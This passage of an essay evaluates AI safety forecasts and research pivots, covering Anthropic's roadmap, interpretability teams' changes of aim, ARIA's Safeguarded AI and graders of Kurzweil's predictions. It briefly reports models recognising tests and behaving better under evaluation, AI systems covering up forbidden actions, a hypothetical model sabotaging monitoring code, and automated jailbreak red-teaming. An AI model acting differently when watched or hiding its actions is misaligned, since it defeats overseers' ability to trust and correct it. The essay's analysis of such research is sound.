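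How much self-grading matters depends on what else is public, and for the policy roadmap it hardly matters. Anthropic met the goal three weeks early. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) covered the proposals' publication on 10 June, and Anthropic (2026) dated the document "June 2026". Someone working only from the log might mark the goal late, because Anthropic didn't declare it met until 8 July, a week after the deadline.

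Readers can also judge the content. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for governments to have the power to block or deter the release of dangerous models, with fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue. Axios judged that this went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, so the proposals were clearly as "ambitious" as Anthropic had promised. People can disagree about whether they would "effectively manage" the risks, and the company admits that its ideas for making society resilient to a loss of control over AI are less developed than the rest.

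Automated red-teaming is harder for outsiders to check, though Anthropic set a fairly good test in advance. Its bug bounty programme pays people who find jailbreaks, and the company wanted an internal method to find at least as much as all the participants combined. It compared the two on eight questions for each of three generations of its biological weapons filters, for a total of 24 comparisons. The automated system did better in 23 and tied in one. It took one or two days each time, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

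That is a strong result, and it came 87 days early. It amounts to fewer than 24 independent successes, because the same eight questions appear three times each. Anthropic also compared its system with the best human submission in each contest, which is a fair way to measure who found the most serious hole, but a crowd might still find a wider variety of smaller ones. Anthropic judged that its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate", and said in October that it would publish more detail.

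Anthropic's policy also requires the company to discuss roadmap changes and missed goals in its Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months, and to commission an outside review about once a year. That review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the results were good. For one Risk Report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had one of its own Claude models compare a draft with internal records. The model found the draft largely faithful but called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". To its credit, Anthropic published the criticism, though a Claude model is not an outside judge of Anthropic.

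### Putting a number on "highly confident"

Anthropic stated its confidence in words, so scoring its forecasts means turning those words into probabilities. Intelligence analysts have worried about this since at least 1951, when a US estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped lead the office that wrote the estimate, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, though they had all agreed to the wording.

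Kent later proposed a fixed scale. US intelligence agencies now have an official one, and so does the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science.

| Kent, 1964 | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |
| – | Very likely: 80–95% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 66–100% |
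| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |

A scale helps only if readers use it. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave people in 24 countries sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the words conveyed. In most countries, the answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range next to each phrase brought the answers closer to the official meaning.

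"Highly confident" is not on any of these scales because US intelligence and the IPCC both treat confidence as separate from likelihood. An analyst can have high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, because the evidence about coins is strong. When Anthropic writes that it has "moderate confidence that we can achieve this goal", it probably means a moderately high probability of success, but it could also mean that Anthropic doesn't have much evidence.

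The IPCC's 2007 report assigned numbers to its confidence terms, a practice the panel later dropped. "High confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being right, and "medium" meant about 5 in 10. With those figures, each of the two "highly confident" successes gets a Brier score of 0.04. The red-teaming success, which was given "moderate confidence", gets 0.25, the same as a coin toss. A scorer who reads "moderate confidence" as 70% would give it 0.09. The scorer's reading of that phrase can therefore cut the score by more than half, even though what Anthropic did is the same.

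A scorer also has to check what each statement of confidence covered, as the alignment goal shows. Anthropic had moderate confidence in maintaining the Constitution and checking the training data, high confidence in the parts of its assessments that did not use interpretability, and moderate confidence in those that did. Using the IPCC's old figures of 50% for moderate confidence and 80% for high, the chance of achieving all three would be 20% if they were independent, and could be as high as 50% if they tended to succeed or fail together. Since the odds of achieving the whole goal were at best even on these figures, missing it does not make Anthropic overconfident.

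The part that clearly fell short scores worse. Red-teaming the alignment arguments seems to belong with the work in which Anthropic had high confidence, though some of that testing would also involve interpretability. If 80% is the right figure for that confidence, this part gets a Brier score of 0.64.

### How little seven results can prove

Anthropic was highly confident about two complete deliverables and delivered both, allowing for the possible one-day delay. A much less reliable company could easily have the same record. If a company succeeds at a fraction p of such goals, and the results are independent, its chance of succeeding twice in a row is p². That chance is 5% when p is about 0.22, so 22% is the one-sided 95% lower bound on the success rate. A company with any higher rate would succeed at both goals more than one time in twenty.

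Anthropic's true rate could be higher than 22%. The two results favour a company that meets 90% of these goals over one that meets half of them by 0.81 to 0.25, or about 3 to 1, but they don't rule out the weaker company. To show with the same certainty that its true rate was at least 80%, Anthropic would need 14 successes in a row. To show that it was at least 90%, it would need 29.

All seven deliverables together are only a little more informative. By the first published dates, five of the seven were on time, which is compatible with a true on-time rate anywhere from about 34% to 95%, using the same 5% cut-off at each end. The later deadlines raise the count to six, but the ranges overlap so much that the difference reflects the choice of baseline more than Anthropic's reliability. The results also aren't independent, because the company moved staff from one security project to another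 in May, which made one goal late and presumably helped another.

The goals also differ too much for one success rate to mean much. The two that Anthropic was highly confident about required it to write a report and choose some projects, which a well-run company can do on time if it wants to. Of the goals it completed, Anthropic had described only automated red-teaming in advance as "a research problem" whose progress might be hard to predict. That early success and the mixed result of the alignment goal are the only evidence here of how well Anthropic forecasts its own research.

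## When the aim changes: interpretability teams and Safeguarded AI

Anthropic renamed one of its roadmap goals and retired another, but it kept most of the roadmap. A pivot is a bigger change, in which the people running an agenda choose a different aim. Once they drop the old aim, nobody can find out whether they would have achieved it, and a scorer has to decide how to treat their earlier claims about it. Two interpretability teams and a British research programme have pivoted since 2025, and all three publicly explained why.

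### Google DeepMind gives up on complete understanding

Interpretability researchers long hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks, much as a programmer might turn a finished program back into readable source code. The comparison comes from a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues, in a passage that includes the condition "If this were possible" but no date (quoted in the forum writer testingthewaters's *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, 2026).

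Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind shared this hope until 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, posted in early December that year, the team explained that it had been working towards a deep, general understanding of networks, which it expected would eventually help make AGI safe. It now chooses problems that matter for safety and checks its progress with "proxy tasks", tests on current models that stand in for problems it expects to face later. One such task is searching a model for a planted flaw.

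Part of the reason was that models had begun to do things worth studying, such as noticing when someone was testing them, and most existing techniques struggled with the models' long chains of reasoning. But the team also thought that ambitious interpretability, including its own, had made disappointing progress.

Much of the disappointment came from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which the team studied for much of 2024. An SAE is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a huge dictionary. Researchers hoped each entry would match a recognisable concept. They judged an SAE by the error in rebuilding the original activations from those few entries. The team found designs with smaller errors but didn't know how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. After six months, it had learned little about whether the approach could work.

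Google DeepMind's team learned more by testing SAEs on a practical task. It had predicted that a detector built from a few readable concepts would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary detector, but this was mostly false. SAEs were better at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as whether a model recognises the person or place in a question. The team decided that SAEs were useful, but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

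A result from Anthropic supported the same conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests had fallen to 0%, because the model had become good at spotting tests and behaved well in them. Nanda said in a talk that the researchers compared the model's activations on a prompt about being in a test with those on a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference as the model worked, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. The subtraction itself could have caused some of the misbehaviour, though the DeepMind team doubts it. The method needed only one pair of prompts and very little understanding of the model. The DeepMind team admits that in 2024 it would have expected SAEs to make this kind of task easier, but they did not beat the simple method.

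Others had similar trouble with SAEs. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that teams mapping the same model got different results, and that an entry labelled "God" might respond to text unrelated to religion.

When the DeepMind team asked itself whether it was giving up on complete reverse-engineering, it answered, "In a strictly technical sense yes". It doesn't claim to have shown that the goal is impossible, and it wants some researchers to continue pursuing it as one bet among several.

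Interpretability researchers used to talk about proving that a model was aligned, but in a companion post, Google DeepMind proposes investigating single incidents instead. If a model puts a security hole into important monitoring code, for example, the team would look for evidence of whether it was scheming or just confused. A scorer can check one such answer much more easily than a proof that covers everything a model might do.

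Nanda changed his mind well before the announcement. He had already stopped hoping for complete reverse-engineering when he recorded an interview with Wiblin in July 2025. The episode's summary suggested that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help. That aim still has no date, but someone could at least try to measure it.

### Anthropic's team turns to work that pays off sooner

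Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. According to Lindsey, its main focus had been a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully, by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts work together. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research that it expected to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also begun to study how models think at other levels of detail.

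Most of Lindsey's reasons concern a growing need for interpretability. Models now do more reasoning without writing it down, and investigators want to know what Claude and other AI systems were "thinking" when they attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey also reports that the old aim, a complete account of a model's mechanisms, has proved difficult, whereas Anthropic already monitors its products partly with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. These tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

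The team can't be late on its full-understanding agenda, because that agenda had no deadline. The pivot does not cancel Anthropic's 2027 interpretability goal, which Dario Amodei set for the whole company. That goal concerns detecting problems in models, which is closer to the team's new work than to its old work. A scorer should keep the goal open with its original wording and deadline.

Counted from the announcement, the new 18-month time frame ends in June 2028, five months after the latest possible deadline for the 2027 goal. A project could therefore produce results exactly when the team hoped and still be too late to help Anthropic reach the goal. The time frame is also a rule for choosing projects, so a project that starts next year will have a later end date. Nobody can score the rule unless the team names a project and states what it should achieve by June 2028.

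### Safeguarded AI drops two planned phases

Safeguarded AI had more specific plans than either interpretability team. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a research funder set up by the UK government, published the programme's first thesis in early 2024, under the software engineer David Dalrymple. ARIA planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use mathematical proofs and models of the world to limit the risks from other AI agents. It wanted safety guarantees like those people expect for nuclear power and passenger aircraft.

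ARIA divided the work into three technical areas. One would build the mathematical tools, another would train AI to use them, and the last would test the result in fields such as energy networks and clinical trials.

| Part | Early plan | What ARIA changed |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Up to £3.5 million in the first year for the theory strand, in 10 to 16 awards | Widened the scope and added £18 million |
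| Machine learning | £1 million for up to five teams to write proposals, then £18 million for one winner; final applications due 1 October 2025 | Moved the £18 million to tools |
| Applications | A first phase to study users' needs, then large grants for an expected two to four groups | Cancelled the second phase and moved the focus to cybersecurity |

The figures in the middle column come from the calls for applicants. Innovate UK KTN's *Safeguarded AI* gives the sum for the theory strand, ARIA (2025) gives the sums and dates for the machine learning strand, and an ARIA procurement notice gives the plan for the applications strand. The 2025 call lists a total programme budget of £59 million, and ARIA's website gives the same figure today.

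ARIA announced in late 2025 that it was turning away from the machine learning work it had planned. Under the original timetable, it would have been choosing the winner of the £18 million by then. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that AI had advanced so quickly that better tools for general models would achieve more than specialised models trained to use those tools. In 2026 ARIA also dropped the second phase of applications, but let the first-phase projects run to their planned end.

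Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In May 2026 she set out a new thesis in *Safeguarded AI* and gave a second reason for the pivot. The original programme was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be released only through gatekeepers. Ammann judged that timely international agreement had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. It is due to finish at the end of 2027.

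These changes can mislead anyone comparing old and new documents. "Technical Area 2" used to mean machine learning, but ARIA now uses the label for applications, which used to be Technical Area 3. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects under the new Technical Area 2. Someone who searched only for the label could conclude that the £18 million award had grown by £4 million and gone to more teams, when ARIA had moved that money elsewhere.

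### Failed, withdrawn or carried over

When a research agenda's aim changes, an old claim can be failed, withdrawn or carried over. It has failed if a test contradicted it or its date passed without the promised event. It is withdrawn if people stopped working towards it before anyone could tell whether it would succeed. It carries over, with its original deadline, if they are still working towards it under the new plan.

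When a team changes its aim, some of its earlier claims can be failed, others withdrawn and others still in place. The DeepMind team's prediction about SAE detectors failed, because researchers tested it and found it mostly false. Its hope of complete reverse-engineering is withdrawn, because the team stopped pursuing it without showing that it was impossible. Anthropic's effort at full understanding is also best described as withdrawn, at least as the team's main focus, but the company's 2027 goal remains in place.

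ARIA withdrew the £18 million award and the second phase of applications. It is also accurate to record that these planned steps did not happen, but "withdrawn" gives the reason, which helps readers judge the underlying idea. Nobody learned whether an £18 million research group could have trained the AI that ARIA wanted, because ARIA never funded one. The toolkit carries over in a more ambitious form, and ARIA can still be held to delivering it by the end of 2027.

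ARIA says one of its assumptions has failed. It had planned to show that people could use powerful AI through a restricted route much safer than an ordinary chatbot. That plan made more sense if developers kept the most dangerous models off the open market. ARIA now writes that rapid progress has falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The word "might" made this a weak forecast, but events could still refute it, and ARIA deserves credit for saying they did.

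### What should a pivot cost?

There is a good case for never penalizing a team for changing its aim. Plans rest on guesses about what will work, and a team that learns something important should act on it. Suppose a research leader gave a plan a 60% chance of success, but learns halfway through that the real chance is 5%. Another approach has a 30% chance of producing something equally useful. If people judge the leader only by whether the original plan succeeds, the leader has a reason to stick with it, even though switching is six times as likely to produce something useful.

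The opposing argument is that a team can avoid ever missing a target by changing it whenever a miss is coming. Its leaders usually see trouble before outsiders do, so they can announce an exciting new aim while the old one still seems to be on track. By then the old aim may have brought in money and staff. DeepMind and ARIA both cited rapid AI progress when they pivoted, and almost any AI research team could do the same in almost any year. The explanation may be true each time, but if it excuses every change of plan, nobody can learn anything from the plans.

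Both sides are right about something, but they conflict less than they seem to. The leader who forecast 60% gets a Brier score of 0.36 if the plan fails and 0.16 if it succeeds. If the leader carries on with a 5% chance of success, the expected score is 0.05 × 0.16 + 0.95 × 0.36, or 0.35. If the leader switches and the old forecast is scored as a failure, the score is 0.36, which is only 0.01 worse. Almost all of the bad score comes from the original overconfidence, which the leader can't undo by carrying on.

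The penalty becomes harmful when people judge the change of aim by the failed forecast. Making the forecast and changing the aim are separate decisions, often made years apart and with different information.

### Lakatos's test

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos worked on a closely related problem around 1970. When a theory makes a wrong prediction, scientists usually change part of it rather than drop it at once, and Lakatos wanted to know when such a change was respectable. He called a change progressive if it predicted something new that observations then confirmed, and degenerating if it only explained away the failure.

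The cases of Uranus and Mercury show the difference. In the 1840s Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated where it should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune within one degree of that spot. Mercury's orbit didn't match Newton's theory either, so in 1859 Le Verrier proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained Mercury's orbit without it. Le Verrier defended Newton's theory in the same way both times, and nobody could have told from the reasoning alone which of the two planets existed.

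The DeepMind team changed its view of what the field needs. It came to think that researchers can do useful safety work with partial understanding and should try the simplest methods first. The team could easily have given a degenerating response instead. Because larger SAEs capture concepts that smaller ones miss, it could have kept blaming every poor result on size and promising better ones from next year's larger SAE.

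To count as progressive, this view has to predict something beyond the disappointments that led to it. It implies that simple tools should often match or beat elaborate ones in new tests. The Sonnet 4.5 result can't confirm this because it helped form the view. Two studies from 2026 are fairer evidence. Black-box tools did best in *AuditBench*, and tools for reading activations brought no advantage in the study by Karvonen and colleagues.

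In its December 2025 companion post, the Google DeepMind team also listed models trained to turn activations into ordinary language among the research it was most excited about. Five months later, Anthropic published its natural language autoencoders, which work this way and did better than earlier tools at finding a planted motive.

On this evidence the pivot looks progressive, but that verdict depends on several judgments by the scorer. The first is whether the team's excitement about a method counts as a prediction that it would work. Counting it as a full prediction would be generous, because the team gave no probability and also listed many other methods, some of which were likely to succeed.

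It is also unclear how much the autoencoders support a preference for simple methods, since they are a complex method that requires training two copies of a large model. The team had said that complex methods were welcome when simpler ones failed, so the result is consistent with its view. But with that exception, the view predicts very little, because a success for either kind of method would fit it. The scorer therefore has to check whether researchers tried the simple methods first.

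The *AuditBench* result fits just as well with the rival view of Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, who wanted the field to put less into reverse-engineering. They would not be surprised that tools that don't examine a model's internals did better. The result supports the pivot over the team's old aim, but it doesn't show that interpretability researchers were right to stay in interpretability.

The verdict also depends on which belief was central to the team's agenda. If it was that people can fully reverse-engineer a network, the team has abandoned it, and an evaluator applying Lakatos's test should compare two separate programmes. If it was that studying models closely will make AGI safer, the team has kept it and changed only the method. The team describes its history in the second way, though someone who joined the field to understand neural networks might prefer the first.

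Finally, nobody knows how long to wait before judging a programme. Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme could recover, and thought it could be reasonable to stay with one as long as its supporters did not deny its poor record. His critic Paul Feyerabend objected that nobody can use a test with no time limit to decide when to stop. This matters less when scoring a schedule claim, which usually has its own time limit. One year of evidence supports calling the DeepMind pivot progressive so far, by a modest margin.

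### Two scores instead of one

Lakatos's condition about the record suggests that a scorer should judge the old claim by its original wording, date and probability, as if the pivot had never happened. The scorer should score the decision to pivot separately, based on what the team knew at the time. The new aim is a new claim and starts with no record. For the same reason, John Wentworth's later, lower odds do not replace his 2021 odds.

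The second score takes more work than the first because it depends on when the evidence against the old plan arrived, how quickly the team responded and whether the new aim was a better use of its time. A team can be right to change its aim and still do so late. The DeepMind team thinks it made serious tactical mistakes in 2024 and would have progressed much faster with practical tests from the start. By its own account, then, it took at least six months longer than necessary to see how limited SAEs were. That criticism is more useful than saying the team was late with complete reverse-engineering, for which it never set a date.

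Evidence that arrived after a decision should count for little in judging it. Nick Cammarata's argument that most neurons have one main function came out ten months after the DeepMind pivot. In another study from Goodfire, the interpretability company where he works, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9%, as testingthewaters reports. If a small share of activations accounts for most of a model's performance, complete reverse-engineering may be more practical than it looked in 2025. The DeepMind team may have reason to reconsider, but it could not have known this result when it pivoted. Anthropic's team announced its change after the Goodfire findings came out, so it is fair to ask whether the team considered them.

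People who agree on the evidence can still disagree about a pivot, because a team's record so far doesn't settle how likely its original aim was to succeed. The DeepMind team concedes that the most important discoveries may come from undirected curiosity, and its members differ over how much of that work to do. If complete understanding were worth 50 times as much as a typical practical result, a 2% chance of achieving it would be worth as much as a certain practical success. Someone who puts the chance at 5% will then think the team pivoted too soon, and someone who puts it at 0.5% will think it pivoted too late.

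ARIA's pivot gets a mixed score. ARIA changed course before committing the £18 million, about 30% of the programme's budget, to specialised models it no longer thought it needed. It also published its reasons and kept the old thesis available. But the new aim is easier in one respect. Ammann points out that HACMS, an earlier US defence research programme, had already shown that formally verified software components were possible in principle. Proving that a program is correct mostly requires a precise description of the program. ARIA had hoped to demonstrate guarantees that, for example, an AI can safely run a power grid, and those also require a trustworthy model of the grid.

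The programme still lists energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials among the areas where it might show results, but its eight newest projects are about cybersecurity. If they succeed by the end of 2027, ARIA will have met a target it set in 2026. That success should not count towards the 2024 plan, under which two to four groups were to test the gatekeeper in the physical world.

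## Ray Kurzweil and other futurists: what happens when outsiders grade vague predictions

Usually only one person scores a claim about an alignment agenda, so it is hard to tell how much the verdict depends on the scorer. The predictions of Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, are a better test because Kurzweil himself, several groups of volunteers and various critics have graded them. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he described life in 2009 and 2019, often in loose words such as "common" and "routinely". The graders' estimates of how many of his predictions came true range from 7% to 94%.

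### Kurzweil grades himself

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 that seemed wrong. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), Kurzweil replied that the book contained 108 predictions and that singling out seven was unfair. He counted 89 as entirely correct and another 13 as "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years, for a total of 94%.

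That October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book. He judged 115 correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. His score fell to 86% because he had changed how he counted.

Kurzweil was right to object to the list of seven, since a critic who looks only for misses will find some in any long list. Grading every prediction solves that problem, but he still decided what counted as a hit. For example, he had predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating it to speech recognition software. He accepted that this had not happened, but marked the prediction "partially correct" because good dictation apps had just reached phones.

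Kurzweil defends the 12 "essentially correct" predictions by describing a bet he made with the computing pioneer Mitch Kapor. Kurzweil bet that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a human in conversation. In a film Kurzweil made, the computer fails in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kapor would then win the bet, but Kurzweil argues that his own vision of the future would have been the right one, because his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries.

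That is a fair answer to someone who says a thing will never happen, but the predicted date was still wrong. If an alignment agenda has to finish before AI becomes dangerous, a four-year delay could make it useless. A scorer who cares about lateness should therefore not count the 12 as correct, which lowers Kurzweil's own score to 78%.

### Volunteers grade him again

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, first marked ten randomly chosen paragraphs of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 himself. He then split the predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each one as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or "cannot decide". *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) gives the ratings from nine volunteers and a separate group on Youtopia, a site where people earned points for doing good. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements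 about 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reported their ratings.

| Grader | What they graded | True or mostly true | False or mostly false | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 predictions for 2009 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% | 2% | 12% |
| Armstrong alone | 10 paragraphs for 2009 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
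| Nine volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| Youtopia volunteers | Predictions for 2009 | 30% | 57% | 13% |
| 34 volunteers | 105 statements for 2019 | 24% | 67% | 10% |

The last column shows the predictions Kurzweil called "partially correct" and those the others could not decide. Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

Chance probably doesn't explain the gap between Kurzweil's score and Armstrong's. If 86% of the paragraphs had been true by Armstrong's standard, a random sample of ten would have included six or fewer true ones only about 4% of the time. Armstrong found five, or six counting the undecided one. He was also lenient about dates, accepting anything that had happened by the end of 2011.

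The volunteers may have made mistakes too. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* thought Kurzweil's strongest reply would be that the volunteers didn't know how far some technologies had spread. The reader suggested showing them Kurzweil's evidence and counting how many changed their minds. Another idea was to give some graders the opposite of each prediction. If 60% of one group agree that a technology is everywhere and 60% of another agree that it is not, people tend to agree with whatever they read.

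For the later exercise, Armstrong told the volunteers to judge the predictions against the world as it was in 2019, not as it was when they graded. Kurzweil had predicted that most meetings and most contact between teachers and students would be remote. This was false in 2019, but the pandemic made it look true a few months later. A scorer who allowed him an extra year would have given him credit for a prediction that looked true only because of the pandemic, which had nothing to do with his reasoning.

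### How far the volunteers agreed

To measure how much the volunteers disagreed, Armstrong calculated the standard deviation of their verdicts on each statement, scored from 1 (true) to 5 (false). It would be 0 if everyone agreed, 1.4 if the verdicts were spread evenly across the scale, and 2 if half the volunteers said "true" and half said "false". The average was 0.97, so two volunteers picked at random would typically have been about one step apart.

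All the volunteers agreed on only five of the 105 statements, and they judged all five false. Most of these were about virtual reality features, such as a fully convincing sense of touch. The volunteers disagreed most, with a standard deviation of 1.7, about whether a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue". The answer depends on which students the volunteer had in mind. If this pattern holds generally, scorers will agree more easily on clear failures than on successes.

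The share of "cannot decide" verdicts varied much less than the share of "true" ones, staying between 10% and 13% in all three volunteer exercises although the volunteers and the target year changed. But not all of those verdicts reflect vague wording, because a volunteer who didn't know the facts could give the same answer. In the later exercise, the statement that received the most "cannot decide" verdicts was hardly a prediction, because it said scientists now recognise that the brain has many specialised regions, which they had known long before 1999.

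### One paragraph or several predictions

Armstrong counted 63 paragraphs of predictions for 2009, which Kurzweil divided into 147 predictions, or about 2.3 per paragraph. If each prediction independently had an 86% chance of being right, a whole paragraph would be right about 70% of the time (0.86 to the power of 2.3). Predictions in the same paragraph usually concern the same technology and tend to succeed or fail together, so the true figure would be between 70% and 86%. A scorer who requires every part of a paragraph to be true could therefore take many points off Kurzweil's score without disputing any facts.

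Splitting a prediction into parts can also give credit for saying very little. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, for a score of 50%. But local roads were already mostly conventional in 1999. IEEE Spectrum criticized Kurzweil for repeatedly joining clearly correct statements to somewhat inaccurate ones.

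### "Cables are disappearing"

One of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 begins, "Cables are disappearing." He then lists computer parts, "such as pointing devices, microphones, displays, printers, and the occasional keyboard", and says that communication between them "uses short-distance wireless technology".

Kurzweil marked this "correct", pointing out that he had not said the cables would already be gone and that wireless connections were spreading. Armstrong, whose office was full of cables, called the prediction weakly true. One of his readers thought even that was too generous, judging Kurzweil clearly right about microphones, wrong about displays and mostly wrong about the other three devices. Another reader marked the whole prediction false because wired mice, printers and displays were still more common than wireless ones.

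All of them knew that wireless devices were spreading and that cables were still common. They differed over the word "uses", which leaves open how much of the communication has to be wireless. The prediction was true if a few wireless printers are enough and false if most devices have to be wireless. "Disappearing" is also vague, since it could apply as soon as the number of cables begins to fall.

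The rest of the book helps narrow this down. Kurzweil predicted that cables between computers and other devices would be almost completely gone by 2019, so he must have expected the change to be well under way by 2009. The phrase "the occasional keyboard" also suggests that people would hardly ever type. Here, "uses" most naturally means "normally uses". The fairest verdict is that cables had begun to disappear, as Kurzweil said, but his more specific statement about the devices was wrong.

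### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Kurzweil might be an unusual case. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky asked whether people who predict the distant future are generally as bad at it as critics say. Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, commissioned Arb Research to score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories, not for having been right.

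Arb left out the fiction and searched 475 files of the authors' other writing, about a third of the total. Its scorers marked each prediction "correct", "incorrect" or "ambiguous or near miss" and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Arb offered readers $5 for each spreadsheet cell they persuaded it to change.

The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead. It gives success rates with ambiguous cases and near misses excluded, counted as wrong, and counted as right. The last column covers only predictions with a difficulty of 4 or 5, again excluding ambiguous cases and near misses.

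| Author | Correct / incorrect / ambiguous or near miss | Ignored | Counted as wrong | Counted as right | Difficult only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 / 29 / 14 | 44% | 35% | 56% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 / 148 / 48 | 47% | 40% | 54% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 / 41 / 7 | 32% | 28% | 39% | 6% |

Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov's predictions, thought Clarke's were fairly solid and dismissed Heinlein's as inaccurate. He called the overall record "fine". In Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) concluded that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

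How graders count near misses changes Asimov's score by 21 percentage points. How they count easy predictions matters even more for Heinlein, because many of his successes were obvious, such as the absence of time travel. He also predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that they would have conquered it, so one of the two predictions was certain to be right.

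Scorers have to judge difficulty after the fact, when many ideas that once seemed bold look obvious. In 1964 Clarke predicted that satellites would let people contact their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were. Arb lowered this prediction's difficulty score from 4 to 3, but Karnofsky thought it was more impressive than the Clarke predictions that had kept a 4.

Karnofsky also separates accuracy from overconfidence. He cites a study that found about 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, to be accurate. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser interpreted those forecasts as expressing 90% to 95% confidence. At 90%, their average Brier score would be 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 from assigning 50% to every forecast. The forecasts could be badly overconfident and still contain interesting ideas.

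### Dan Luu's stricter count

In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu also graded futurists, starting from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones, and reached a much harsher conclusion. Luu gave Kurzweil 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. Luu found John Naisbitt and Alvin Toffler mostly too vague to score, and set aside others whose predictions were mainly about the distant future.

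Part of the gap arises because Luu and Karnofsky graded different people. Luu would have scored the three novelists lower than Arb did, but accepted that they would still score well above the futurists. Much of the rest of the gap comes from their grading rules.

Luu left out statements that something "may well" happen, because nothing could prove them wrong, and often left out predictions that an existing trend would continue. Arb had marked some of both kinds as correct. Luu also counted near misses as wrong and usually required every part of a prediction to be true.

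Luu graded Kurzweil's predictions from a Wikipedia summary instead of the book. This was reasonable, because an associate of Kurzweil's had cited the summary in support of the 86% figure. But Kurzweil wrote that computers with high-resolution displays would "range from rings and pins and credit cards" up to thin books, while in the summary, people "use" computers of those sizes. That is a stronger claim, since a product can exist when hardly anyone uses it. Luu's 7% is 4 correct predictions out of 59. Including some borderline cases would have made it 7 out of 62, or 11%.

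The volunteers' verdicts for 2019 allow a better comparison of the two sides, because both used the same data. Karnofsky compared the 24% of verdicts that were "true" or "weakly true" with the 67% that were "false" or "weakly false". Only 12% of all verdicts were plainly "true". Luu instead averaged the verdicts on each statement and found that only 3 of the 105 averages, about 3%, were closest to "true".

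Luu considered the pooled percentages meaningless because volunteers could skip statements. Skipping is a serious problem for the 2009 exercise, in which most volunteers rated fewer than half of the statements. It matters much less for the 2019 exercise, in which 24 of the 34 volunteers rated all 105 statements and the average volunteer rated 91.

Averaging can also hide a majority opinion. If seven out of ten people call a statement true and three call it weakly false, the average is 1.9, which rounds to "weakly true". Luu's 3% is therefore the share of statements that nearly everyone accepted as true, which is a much stricter test than majority agreement.

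Luu also objected to giving Kurzweil credit for boldness when his successes were mostly dull, such as the absence of a global economic collapse. This good objection also applies to high scores. Luu reports that the economist Bryan Caplan won all 23 of his public bets, mostly by betting against people who made wild claims. Caplan's perfect record shows good judgment about which bets to take, but it is little evidence of whether he could have predicted new technology such as the smartphone.

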